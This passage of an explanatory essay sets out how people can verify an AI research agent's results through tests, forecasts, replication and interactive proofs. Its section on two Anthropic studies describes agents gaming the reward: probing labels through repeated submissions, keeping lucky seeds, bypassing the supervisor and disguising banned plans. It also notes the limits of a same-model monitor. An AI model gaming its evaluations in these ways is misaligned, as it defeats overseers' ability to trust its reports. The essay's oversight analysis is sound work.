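When the result is a program, the overseer can run it on inputs the system has never seen and compare the output with answers she already knows. For example, the chemist could give the agent's yield calculator instrument files from old reactions whose yields her colleagues have measured carefully. She should also include a damaged file, which the program ought to reject. This would expose a leftover line that reports 91% whenever a file fails to load.

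The number of tests limits what passing them can show. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests, and about a 5% chance of passing 300. These figures assume that the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. If no test includes a damaged file, passing all 300 provides no evidence about how the program handles damaged files. Eigner and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough, and a substantial share of the solutions previously counted as correct then failed.

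### Forecasts of measurements nobody has taken

A claim about the world outside a computer needs a different test. Medvedev and colleagues built a system in which an AI agent states its assumptions, a person approves them, and Lean checks the reasoning that follows. On four small tasks, such as predicting when a cup of coffee will cool to 60 °C, the proofs ran to as many as 428 lines, of which the person had to read between 16 and 97. Lean cannot check whether the assumptions are true, so the overseer also needs measurements. The most convincing are those taken after the system made its prediction.

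Suppose the chemist picks four new conditions and asks the agent how likely the additive is to raise the yield by at least 3 points under each. She puts the same questions to a frozen copy of the model from before the experiments, and only then runs the reactions.

| New condition | Agent's forecast | Frozen copy's forecast | Did the yield rise by 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different solvent | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |
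| Higher temperature | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Cheaper catalyst | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Ten times the volume | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |

She can score the forecasts with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It counts each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and takes the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

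The agent's squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average to a score of 0.125. The frozen copy scores 0.255. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the copy did no better than that. The agent's advantage suggests that it learned something from the experiments that applies beyond the conditions it tested, though four forecasts are far too few to be confident.

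Exaggerating a forecast worsens the expected score under this rule. If the true probability of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. An agent that forecast the same four outcomes as 1, 1, 0 and 1 would be wrong only once but score 0.25.

A low score is weak evidence of skill if the questions are easy. When only 5% of additives raise the yield, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores about 0.05 without knowing anything about individual additives. The chemist should therefore choose the conditions herself and compare the agent with a simple baseline. Someone other than the agent should also take the measurements, because an agent that runs the laboratory can influence the outcomes it has forecast.

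### Two studies of automated researchers

Anthropic has published two studies in which AI agents learned by experiment which training methods work, and its researchers then tested the agents' findings on data held out of the search. In the April 2026 study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the agents raised the PGR to 0.97 on a weak-to-strong task in which the student had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces, and a remote server scored the agents' predictions. Some of the test questions came from different datasets than the training questions.

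The researchers then tried the agents' best method on other tasks, changing only its settings. Its PGR was 0.94 on checking mathematics answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, because it relied on the student's own initial predictions, which were weaker on that task. The researchers also tried another high-scoring method, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems. It improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that a better way of eliciting the model's preferences might have helped.

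The agents hacked the reward in several ways. They could submit as often as they liked, so an agent could find the correct label for a question by changing only that answer and seeing whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. In an extreme case, an agent also trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries.

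Testing on held-out data did not expose all of this. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on test questions from outside the training distribution, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns. These methods produced correct answers, but the study was about how to learn from a weak supervisor, and a method that ignores the supervisor can't show that.

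The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, closed several of these loopholes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, trying to improve the model's results on three to five public benchmarks at once. Each method was scored by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers and never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method in writing before learning its result, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules.

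On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods did better than the untrained models in almost all tests with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

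The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers submitted ideas. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the highest score among roughly 150 methods, so it partly reflects luck.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these, the agent trained the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into its training data or disguised a banned plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor, like the agents, was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may miss the same problems the agents do, and the true rate of cheating may be higher than the 2.4% it caught.

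The held-out benchmark measured only the behaviour it was built for. Chen and colleagues also checked that training had not damaged the models' general abilities, but each test had a few hundred questions, so this check could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed the check. The study did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

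In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit itself, so this result is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiments.

### When the system can optimise against the test

An overseer should assume that a system will find weaknesses in any test it can query often enough. When Wen and colleagues limited the number of submissions, the agents used them more carefully, and the hacks stopped only at very strict limits, around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. It is safer to keep one test out of the search and use it once, after the system has committed to its method in writing. If the system then revises the method in response to the result, the next test needs new data.

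The final test should also be of a different kind from the ones the system practised on, since data from a similar source may contain the same shortcuts. It helps to check the explanation for a score separately from the score itself. In the April study, for instance, the researchers could shuffle the weak supervisor's labels and train again. If the method still scored well, it could not have been learning from the supervisor. For a proof, someone other than the system should write the formal statement before the search begins, so that the system cannot replace it with an easier one.

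A search for the highest score can select a measurement error even when nobody is trying to cheat. Chemists often estimate a reaction's yield by separating the mixture in a column and measuring how much ultraviolet light the product absorbs. An additive that leaves the column at the same time as the product and absorbs the same light raises the reading without producing anything. In a screen of 1,000 additives, one like this could easily rank first. The chemist should therefore also measure the yield another way, such as by purifying the product and weighing it. Repeating the reaction and measuring it with the same kind of instrument would probably give the same false reading.

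## Repeating the experiment

The chemist can repeat the agent's work in three ways. She can run its code again on the same data, run the reaction again to get new data, or test the claim by another method, such as weighing the purified product. Strictly, only the second is replication, which means repeating an experiment with new data to see whether it gives the same result. People often call all three replication, which is a problem because each catches different errors.

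### What each kind of repeat can catch

Running the same code on the same data shows whether the analysis produces the reported number. It exposes missing files, steps done by hand, and copying errors in the report. It can't expose a mistake in the code, because a line that wrongly sets the yield to 91% will do so every time. The University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* describes this repeat as a basic accuracy check, since it does not test whether the measures are valid or whether the result holds up with new data.

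Published work often fails even this check. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a random sample of 600 papers and found that data had been made available for only 24%. Of the 143 papers they could assess, 53.6% reproduced precisely. According to the University of Stirling, the rate was 75% for papers with shared data and code, but 11% where analysts had to rebuild the dataset from its original source.

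Another analyst can also analyse the same data in her own way, which exposes conclusions that depend on one person's choices. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts did this for each of 100 claims, one per study. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses but found nearly the same effect size in only 34%.

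Repeating an experiment can reveal that a result came from luck or a one-off accident, such as a mislabelled vial. Errors that recur every time, such as the false reading from an additive that absorbs ultraviolet light, can be exposed only by another method. Ding and colleagues mention such a case at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesized dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified them. Making the compounds again and identifying them in the same way would not have answered that objection.

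A second method has its own errors. For instance, weighing the purified product underestimates the yield, because some product is always lost in purification. If the two methods give different yields, the chemist still has to find out which one is wrong.

### The chance that a positive result is true

How much the company should believe before anyone repeats anything depends on three numbers. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined them in a short formula. R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, here the ratio of effective to ineffective additives. The false-positive rate, α, is the chance that an ineffective additive passes the test. Power, written 1 − β, is the chance that an effective one passes. For every ineffective additive there are R effective ones, so the screen produces (1 − β)R true positives for every α false ones:

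chance that a positive result is true = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 additives are effective, the power is 0.8 and the false-positive rate is 5%. On average, the screen then picks out 8 of the 10 effective additives and 49.5 (5%) of the other 990. Only 8 of the roughly 57 positive results, or 14%, are true.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to replications. If the chemist retests every positive independently, with the same power and error rate, 80% of the 8 effective additives pass again, but only 5% of the 49.5 ineffective ones do. The chance that a positive result is true rises from 14% to 72% if the second test is also positive, and falls to about 3% if it is negative.

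This depends on the replication's errors being independent of the agent's. If the replicator uses the same faulty procedure as the agent and so repeats half of the false positives, the figure is only 21%. Repeating the work again with the same fault lowers it slightly, because the false positives caused by the fault recur every time, while each round misses one in five effective additives.

| Evidence for an additive | Effective additives left | Ineffective additives left | Chance that it works |
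|---|---|---|---|
| Positive in the screen | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Also positive in one independent replication | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Also positive in two independent replications | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Also positive in one replication that repeats half of the false positives | 6.4 | 24.8 | 21% |
| Also positive in two such replications, with the same fault | 5.1 | 24.8 | 17% |

Ioannidis also added a term for bias, meaning choices in design, analysis or reporting that turn negative results into positive ones. If bias does this to one negative result in ten, the chance that a positive result from the additive screen is true falls from 14% to about 5%.

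Running more agents can also make the reported results less reliable. Suppose ten copies of the agent each screen all 1,000 additives, and the company accepts any additive that at least one copy reports as effective. The company accepts almost every effective additive, but also about 397 ineffective ones, so an accepted additive has a 2.5% chance of working. If the company instead requires at least four of the ten copies to report an additive, that chance rises to about 91%, provided that the copies make independent errors. The company therefore needs to know how many copies ran, including those that found nothing.

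Some statisticians think the formula is too pessimistic. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but object that Ioannidis's model severely reduces the weight of the evidence from studies. The 14% is also an average over weak and strong positives, so it may not fit a particular result. Suppose effective additives raise the yield by 5 points, single measurements have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the screen counts any gain above 3.3 points as positive. These numbers give roughly the power and error rate above. An additive that barely passes then has about a 3% chance of being effective, while one with a gain of 8 points has about a 91% chance.

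A large gain is good evidence against luck but much weaker evidence against measurement error, which can produce a gain of any size. Ioannidis warns that very large effects may be signs of large bias.

### How often human replications succeed

Researchers now have a good deal of evidence on how often replications of human studies succeed. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. The replicators used the original materials when they could get them, asked the original authors to review their plans, and registered those plans publicly before collecting data. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect fell by half, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20. The strength of the original evidence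 predicted whether a replication would succeed better than the experience of the original or replication team did.

A much larger project found a somewhat higher rate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers. They found a significant result in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% of the papers when each paper was weighted equally. The median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

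Replication rates vary by field and place. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* reports a rate of 28%. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* covers 35 hypotheses. Of these, 56% replicated in the United States, where most of the original studies took place, 50% in France, 45% in Switzerland and 41% in India. A failed replication can therefore mean that a finding holds only under some conditions. An additive might work with one supplier's catalyst but not another's, and the company would want to know that before building a process around the additive.

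The rates also depend on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions on their data and got rates from 29% to 75%. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, studied how such measures behave at the sample sizes in this project, and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite verdict. They also combined each pair of studies into a single estimate, correcting for the original having been chosen because it was positive. These estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's. The agent's figure for the winning additive is the best of 1,000 and probably too high, so the chemist should likewise rely mainly on the new runs to estimate the gain.

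These rates do not apply directly to AI systems, which may test many more hypotheses than a human team and report a different share of them. But they show that many findings fail to replicate even after peer review and publication, so a well-written paper is not enough support for an agent's result.

### Choosing the number of trials

A replication that is too small provides very little evidence. If its power is only 0.2, an effective additive fails the test 80% of the time, so a failure lowers the company's probability that the additive works only from 14% to about 12%.

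To choose a sample size, the chemist first decides on the smallest improvement that would matter. Suppose 62% of the factory's batches meet a purity standard, and the additive would be worth using if it raised this to 70%. For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

trials per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

An arm is one of the two groups, with or without the additive. The 1.96 comes from a 5% false-positive rate, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 from 80% power. With rates of 0.62 and 0.70, the term in square brackets is 0.4456 and the squared difference is 0.0064, so she needs about 546 batches in each arm. If the true rate with the additive is only 66%, she needs about 2,260, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of batches.

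Measured quantities usually need far fewer runs than pass/fail counts. About seven runs per arm are enough to detect a 3-point gain in yield when single runs vary by 2 points. This is a reason to measure something continuous, such as the percentage of impurity in each batch, instead of counting how many batches pass.

Replicators often choose a sample size based on the effect that the original study reported, which is likely an overestimate. The replications by Tyner and colleagues had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects. But the effects they found were typically less than half as large, so they had less power to detect them.

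### How well AI agents repeat published work

A company with many results to check might ask another AI agent to repeat them. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers set a computing budget and chose one result in advance, usually from the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the central claim. Four agents, each based on a different developer's model, tried every paper once. A language model then graded the runs from their logs and outputs, ignoring the agents' own verdicts. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

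Success depended heavily on what the original researchers had released. The best agent reproduced 41% of results when code, data and trained weights were available. The best rate fell to 27% without the weights, when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% without code, when it had to implement the method from the paper. Computing power was rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average.

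Success on earlier benchmarks also depended on the task. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models score near the maximum on CORE-Bench, where agents re-run released code from papers already known to be reproducible. On *ReplicationBench* (2025), where agents try to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, the best models of the time scored just above 20%. Human researchers did much better in one sustained effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, reproducing 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without the original code, though the papers were different and the researchers did not face the same limits.

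Three of the four agents in RECLAIM ran on open-weight models, and all four used a deliberately plain agent program, so the best systems of late 2026 would probably score higher. But even a perfect score would show only that the agents can re-run or rebuild an analysis, mostly on the original data. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) comes closer to strict replication. It covers 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences and does not give the agent the new data it needs.

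An agent's failure to repeat a result is therefore weak evidence against it. Suppose an agent confirms 15% of the true results it tries to rebuild from scratch, and 5% of the false ones. If the company was 80% sure of a result beforehand, a failure should lower its confidence only to 78%, while a success should raise it to about 92%. When an agent reports a refutation, a person should check the attempt. The organizers of a reproduction challenge at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, rechecked every refutation that agents reported.

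### Making the replicator independent

In the additive example, sharing half of the original errors reduced the value of a replication from 72% to 21%, so the company should make the second attempt as different from the first as practical. The replicator can be another developer's model, and should write its own code from a description of the experiment. It should not have access to the first agent's notes or reported yield. An agent with access to the yield can keep adjusting its analysis until it gets the same number. It can also copy the number, so the grader in RECLAIM gave a score of zero to any run that echoed a figure from the paper.

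A different model repeating the experiment in the same laboratory would still use the same equipment and materials. If the improvement came from a trace of metal in the bottle of additive, a replication using that bottle would show the same improvement. Another laboratory, with its own instruments and a fresh supply of the additive, would have a good chance of exposing the mistake.

Models from different developers may also make the same mistakes. They learn from much of the same public text, so they could all pick up a popular but mistaken method from it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, for instance, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reached a negative conclusion about the detector from experiments that were too small, so it would have been misleading to count the second result as a replication of the first.

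RECLAIM has more data and similar results. A small set of mistakes accounted for most failures across the four agents. The most common, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This shows that the models tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, but not that they give the same wrong answer to the same question. Models can also differ widely. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study in which the share of AI-written papers judged comparable to human work ranged from 14% to 82% depending on which model judged them.

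A company can measure the overlap for its own work. The chemist could collect 40 old results that looked positive but turned out to be false, and give the second model the same starting material without the outcome. The 21% in the table is a fair guide if the model repeats 20 of the false results, but the figure is close to the 72% for an independent replicator if it repeats only two. This test can't detect faults that nobody has discovered yet, so the true overlap may be larger.

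The more independent a repeat of an experiment is, the harder it is to interpret a failure. If another laboratory uses a different model, new code and a new batch of the additive, and the gain disappears, any of these changes might be the reason. The laboratory can then restore the original conditions one at a time until the gain returns.

### Which results to repeat

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, doubts that better models alone will let checking keep up with the supply of easily produced, plausible results, since people who benefit from producing many results can keep using unreliable models. He proposes, among other things, that researchers publish a map of which claims rest on which evidence and assumptions. Such a map would also help an overseer find the few results that everything else depends on and repeat those first.

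Repeating the experiment in stages takes far fewer runs. Testing each of the roughly 57 positive additives seven times, plus seven runs without any additive, would take about 406 runs. If the chemist instead first repeats each additive once, about nine should pass again. Testing those nine seven times each, plus seven runs without an additive, brings the total for both stages to about 127. She loses one or two effective additives in the first stage, which matters little if the company needs only one.

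Another replication becomes less valuable as evidence accumulates. Suppose the company would lose $100,000 if it changed its process to use an additive that does nothing, and an independent replication costs $2,000. After the screen alone, the additive has an 86% chance of being useless, and a replication would detect that 95% of the time, so it saves about $82,000 on average. After one successful replication, a second saves about $27,000, and after two, a third saves only about $2,200. By then another replication is hardly worth its cost, especially as it might also lead the company to reject an additive that works.

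The company should also choose at random a few results that seem unimportant and repeat them. Otherwise it would learn nothing about how reliable the agent's ordinary work is, and an agent that could predict which results people check might be careful only with those.

### When nobody can repeat the experiment

Suppose the agent reports that the mixture explodes above 140 °C. Nobody should test this in the factory, but the chemist can heat a few milligrams in a calorimeter, an instrument that measures the heat a reaction releases. The result may not hold for a large tank, which loses heat more slowly than a tiny sample. In the meantime, the company can keep the temperature well below 140 °C. This does little harm if the claim is false, so the company doesn't need to wait for a replication.

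Slow experiments need a faster substitute. If the agent claims that the additive makes a catalyst last five years, the chemist can age the catalyst at a higher temperature for a few months. She has to assume that heat causes the same kind of wear as time. It makes sense for her to start a test at normal temperature on the same day, so that she can check the accelerated results against its early readings.

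Some events, such as an accident at a plant, happen only once. Investigators can still withhold part of the data from the agent, then test its explanation on that part. They can also have a second team analyse all the data without knowing the first conclusion, or look for existing data that the agent never used, such as the records of a neighbouring plant. In the project by Tyner and colleagues, replications that used existing data succeeded about as often as those that collected new data, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

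## Checking conclusions drawn from more data than the overseer can collect or read

An agent can also draw a conclusion from more data than anyone else could collect or read. Suppose the company's agent studies the records of 5 million batches and reports a rule for predicting which batches will fail inspection. The chemist can inspect a few thousand new batches, which is enough to estimate how often the rule is wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows that about 4,600 random batches are enough to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the rule is.

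Suppose the rule turns out to be wrong on 15% of batches. She still cannot tell how close this is to the best possible error rate. If failures are largely a matter of luck, no rule may do better. But there might be a rule with a 3% error rate that the agent missed or withheld. To find out on her own, she would have to learn the best rule, which could take millions of batches.

### Proofs from an untrusted prover

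Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) asked in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* whether someone in the agent's position could convince the chemist with much less data. They used an interactive proof, in which a prover, who may be lying, exchanges messages with a verifier and tries to convince it that a claim is true. Here the agent is the prover and the chemist is the verifier, although in practice a program would do her calculations.

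The two sides first fix a class of rules, H, such as all rules that set one temperature limit for each product. A rule's loss, L(h), is the probability that it is wrong about a new batch, and L(H) is the lowest loss that rules in the class can reach. The chemist wants a rule that satisfies

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where ε is a margin she chooses, for instance 0.05. She also chooses δ, the risk of a wrong verdict that she will tolerate. If the prover is honest, she must accept a rule that satisfies the inequality with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prover cheats, the probability that she accepts a rule that violates it must be at most δ, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues call this PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from examples.

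The guarantee holds only if the chemist draws her own samples at random from the kind of batches she wants to predict, and the agent has no influence over them. But she does not have to trust the agent's data. Cryptographic protocols can prove that a company ran a computation exactly as it promised, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these protocols cannot detect skewed training data.

Verification is easy if some rule in the class is almost never wrong. The chemist then only has to measure the error of the proposed rule, and the number of samples she needs does not depend on the size of the class. Verification is difficult when every rule makes mistakes, because she also needs evidence that all the other rules do badly.

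### A certificate that no rule does much better

Suppose that, for a single product, each rule in the class predicts failure whenever the temperature reaches some limit. The agent proposes a limit that mispredicts 15% of batches. To show that other limits are not much better, it claims that 8% of all batches stayed below 140 °C but failed, and that another 8% reached 150 °C or more but passed.

Any limit of 140 °C or higher is wrong about all the batches that failed below 140 °C. Any lower limit is wrong about all those that passed at 150 °C or more. Every possible limit is therefore wrong at least 8% of the time, and the chemist can check the two percentages with a modest sample. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a pair of temperatures a certificate of loss. For a company with d products, each with its own limit, the protocol has five steps:

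1. The prover uses its data to learn a rule whose loss is close to the lowest possible.
2. For each product, it finds two temperatures like those above, chosen so that the two groups of exceptions are equally large, and works out their share of all batches.
3. It sends the rule, the temperatures and the shares to the verifier. The sum of the shares, one per product, is a lower bound on the loss of every rule in the class.
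4. The verifier measures the proposed rule's loss on her own random sample, and rejects the rule if the loss is clearly more than twice the lower bound.
5. She sorts another random sample into the 2d groups of exceptions, plus one group for all other batches. If the counts do not fit the claimed shares, she rejects.

She allows twice the lower bound in step 4 because a certificate can always prove a lower bound of half the lowest possible loss, but not always a higher one. The protocol therefore guarantees only that L(h) is at most 2L(H) + ε. If the best rule is wrong on 10% of batches, she might accept one that is wrong on slightly more than 20%.

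Step 5 reduces the number of samples needed. With 10,000 products there are 20,001 groups, and measuring each group's share separately would take at least tens of thousands of samples. Testing whether all the shares together fit the claim takes a number that grows roughly with the square root of d.

### Proofs about distributions

The same test works for claims about how often things occur. Suppose the agent has analysed every order a chemical supplier has received, and claims that customers order each of the million compounds in the catalogue equally often. The chemist draws 10,000 random orders and counts the pairs of orders for the same compound. There are about 50 million pairs, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so she expects about 50 matches. If customers order only half of the compounds, she should find about 100, and luck would very rarely make one case look like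 the other. She can test the claim after seeing at most 1% of the compounds because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of orders.

When the shares are unequal, the agent can send a complete table of them. The chemist's program calculates whatever she wants to know from the table, such as how many compounds customers ever order, and she uses her samples only to test the table. Estimating that number from the sampled orders alone would be much harder, because most of the rarely ordered compounds would not appear in her sample.

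Chiesa and Gur began the study of such proofs in 2018. In their proof system, the verifier needs on the order of √n samples, where n is the number of possible items (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026, *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*). Chiesa and Gur allow the honest prover to know the distribution completely, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues require it to be able to work from a reasonable number of samples.

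Herman and Rothblum have developed this work since 2022. The early results covered only properties that stay the same when the items are renamed, such as the number of different compounds. They did not cover a claim that most orders are for toxic compounds, which depends on which compounds they are. Herman and Rothblum covered properties that depend on what the items are in 2024 and 2025, and *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that this made the work more relevant to machine learning. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) cites their 2025 system for verifying "any (reasonable) distribution property". That system is computationally sound, meaning it protects the verifier only against provers with limited computing power.

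### How much data the prover saves

Learning theorists measure how rich a class of rules is by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way. If each rule sets one temperature limit per product, d equals the number of products. Learning a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class takes about d/ε² samples.

Mutreja and Shafer proved that a verifier always needs at least about √d/ε² samples, however much the prover knows. If the inspection results for d kinds of batch are like tosses of fair coins, every rule is wrong half the time, and an honest prover can offer nothing better. If the coins are slightly biased, a better rule exists, but a dishonest prover can send exactly the messages that an honest one would send about fair coins. The verifier can detect this only from its own samples, and it needs about √d/ε² of them to tell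 slightly biased coins from fair ones.

Mutreja and Shafer also gave a protocol that comes close to this limit. It applies to rules that predict failure when a measurement falls into any of d ranges, takes about √d/ε^2.5 samples, and removes the factor of 2 from the guarantee. The rough counts below are for one million items, with ε at 0.1 in the last two rows. They leave out constant factors and some logarithms, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

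| Problem | Samples without a prover | Verifier's samples with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how many of one million items ever occur | 72,000 | 1,000 |
| Finding the best rule made of one million ranges | 100 million | 320,000 |
| Finding the best rule in any class with a VC dimension of one million | 100 million | at least 100,000 |

The original protocol for temperature limits looks much worse at this accuracy. Its bound contains the factor 1/ε⁶, which puts the verifier's sample count at about 14 billion, far more than she would need to learn the rule herself. Goldwasser and colleagues believe a better test would reduce the factor to 1/ε².

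To reduce the number of samples the verifier needs, the honest prover must use a very large number itself. In Mutreja and Shafer's protocol, it needs about d²/ε⁴ samples, which is 10 quadrillion for a million ranges. With the company's 5 million records, the agent could prove its case only for rules with up to about 22 ranges. The chemist would then need about 1,500 samples to verify a 22-range rule, compared with 2,200 to learn it without the agent. Better protocols may need less data, but current theory offers the verifier large savings mainly when the prover has an enormous amount of data.

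For some classes of rules, the verifier saves almost no samples. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every rule is wrong about exactly half of the possible inputs when the true answer is always yes, so the best rule is the one whose mistakes fall on the rarest inputs. If the verifier may accept only rules from the class, she has to find out which inputs are rare, and this takes almost as many samples as learning does. By contrast, they designed the class of temperature limits to have simple certificates, so its saving may not carry over to the rules that companies use.

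### Spot checks on delegated experiments

The prover can be more useful when it can run experiments under conditions the verifier chooses. In a method Goldwasser and colleagues call query delegation, the verifier sends a long list of inputs, the prover returns the answers, and the verifier checks them against a few measurements of her own.

For example, the chemist could send the agent 100,000 sets of reaction conditions, including 300 that she has already measured and that the agent cannot recognise. If all 300 answers agree with her measurements, an error rate above 1% is unlikely, as it is for a program that passes 300 random tests. She can then learn a rule from the 100,000 answers herself, using a method that tolerates a small share of wrong ones. The number of measurements she needs does not depend on how complicated the rule is.

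However, the theory assumes that the same conditions always give the same answer. Real yields vary from run to run, so even an honest agent would fail some of the checks, and the chemist would have to decide how much disagreement to allow. She also needs a way to choose realistic conditions without expensive data.

The interactive version for a broad family of yes/no functions, including decision trees, works similarly. The verifier arranges her questions so that she already knows some of the answers from her random samples. Computer scientists widely believe that nobody can learn this family efficiently from random samples alone, so the prover lets her do what would otherwise be practically impossible. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for further classes of yes/no functions.

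This work is still some way from applying to current AI systems. There is usually no guarantee that a large neural network's result is close to the best in any class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a weaker goal, in which the verifier accepts a result only if it does about as well as a particular algorithm would on good data. They give protocols for some algorithms that learn by querying averages over the data. Their paper and the one by Goldwasser and colleagues contain theorems but no experiments on language models.

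### Hypotheses that people can read

Even if the proof succeeds, the chemist may not understand the rule. The proof covers batches like those she sampled, and she cannot tell from it whether the rule will still hold if the supplier changes. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes putting what a model has learned into a form that people can use to make such predictions themselves.

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains the idea with a set of training photographs of dogs in which every husky stands on snow. A neural network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of the image mean a husky. This rule fits the training photographs just as well as the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, but it fails for a husky on grass. People would find the rule about the dog's appearance more plausible even if they did not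 know the breed. Barnes calls the method imitative generalisation because the model learns to imitate how people apply what they know to new cases.

The method searches for a text, Z, containing hypotheses and background facts, that gets the highest score on

log(prior plausibility of Z) + sum of log(probability given to each correct answer by a person who assumes Z).

People judge how plausible the text Z is before they look at the data. They also predict the answers to individual cases, assuming Z is true. They cannot do this for 5 million batches, so a model learns to imitate their judgements from a sample and then judges the remaining batches. Once the search has found the best Z, people use it to predict some of the new cases, and a model learns to imitate those predictions too. People only ever have to consider Z and one case at a time.

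Suppose 6 of 20 past batches failed, and there are three hypotheses about why. Wet catalyst happened to arrive only on Tuesdays, so blaming the catalyst and blaming the day lead to the same predictions. Under either hypothesis, people give a probability of 90% to what happened in 18 of the batches and 10% to what happened in the other two.

| Hypothesis | Prior plausibility | Log of prior | Fit to the 20 batches | Score |
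|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet catalyst makes batches fail | 0.2 | −1.6 | −6.5 | −8.1 |
| Batches fail on Tuesdays | 0.001 | −6.9 | −6.5 | −13.4 |
| Each batch has a 30% chance of failing | 0.5 | −0.7 | −12.2 | −12.9 |

The catalyst hypothesis wins because people find it 200 times as plausible as the Tuesday hypothesis, though it fits the data no better. The company will benefit from this choice when a wet delivery arrives on a Thursday, because the two hypotheses lead to different predictions in that case.

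The data can still outweigh people's first impressions, which matters because a real discovery may look implausible. Each batch that the Tuesday hypothesis gets right and the catalyst hypothesis gets wrong multiplies the odds in favor of the Tuesday hypothesis by 9. Three such batches would multiply them by 729, enough to overcome the factor of 200.

### When the best hypothesis is too large to read

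A text containing everything a model has learned might be far too long, or impossible to write. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to identify dogs in pictures by following written instructions. The person would have to go through each picture pixel by pixel, calculating edges and shapes. People are at least good at vision, and Barnes finds it much less clear how anyone could explain what a model knows about protein folding.

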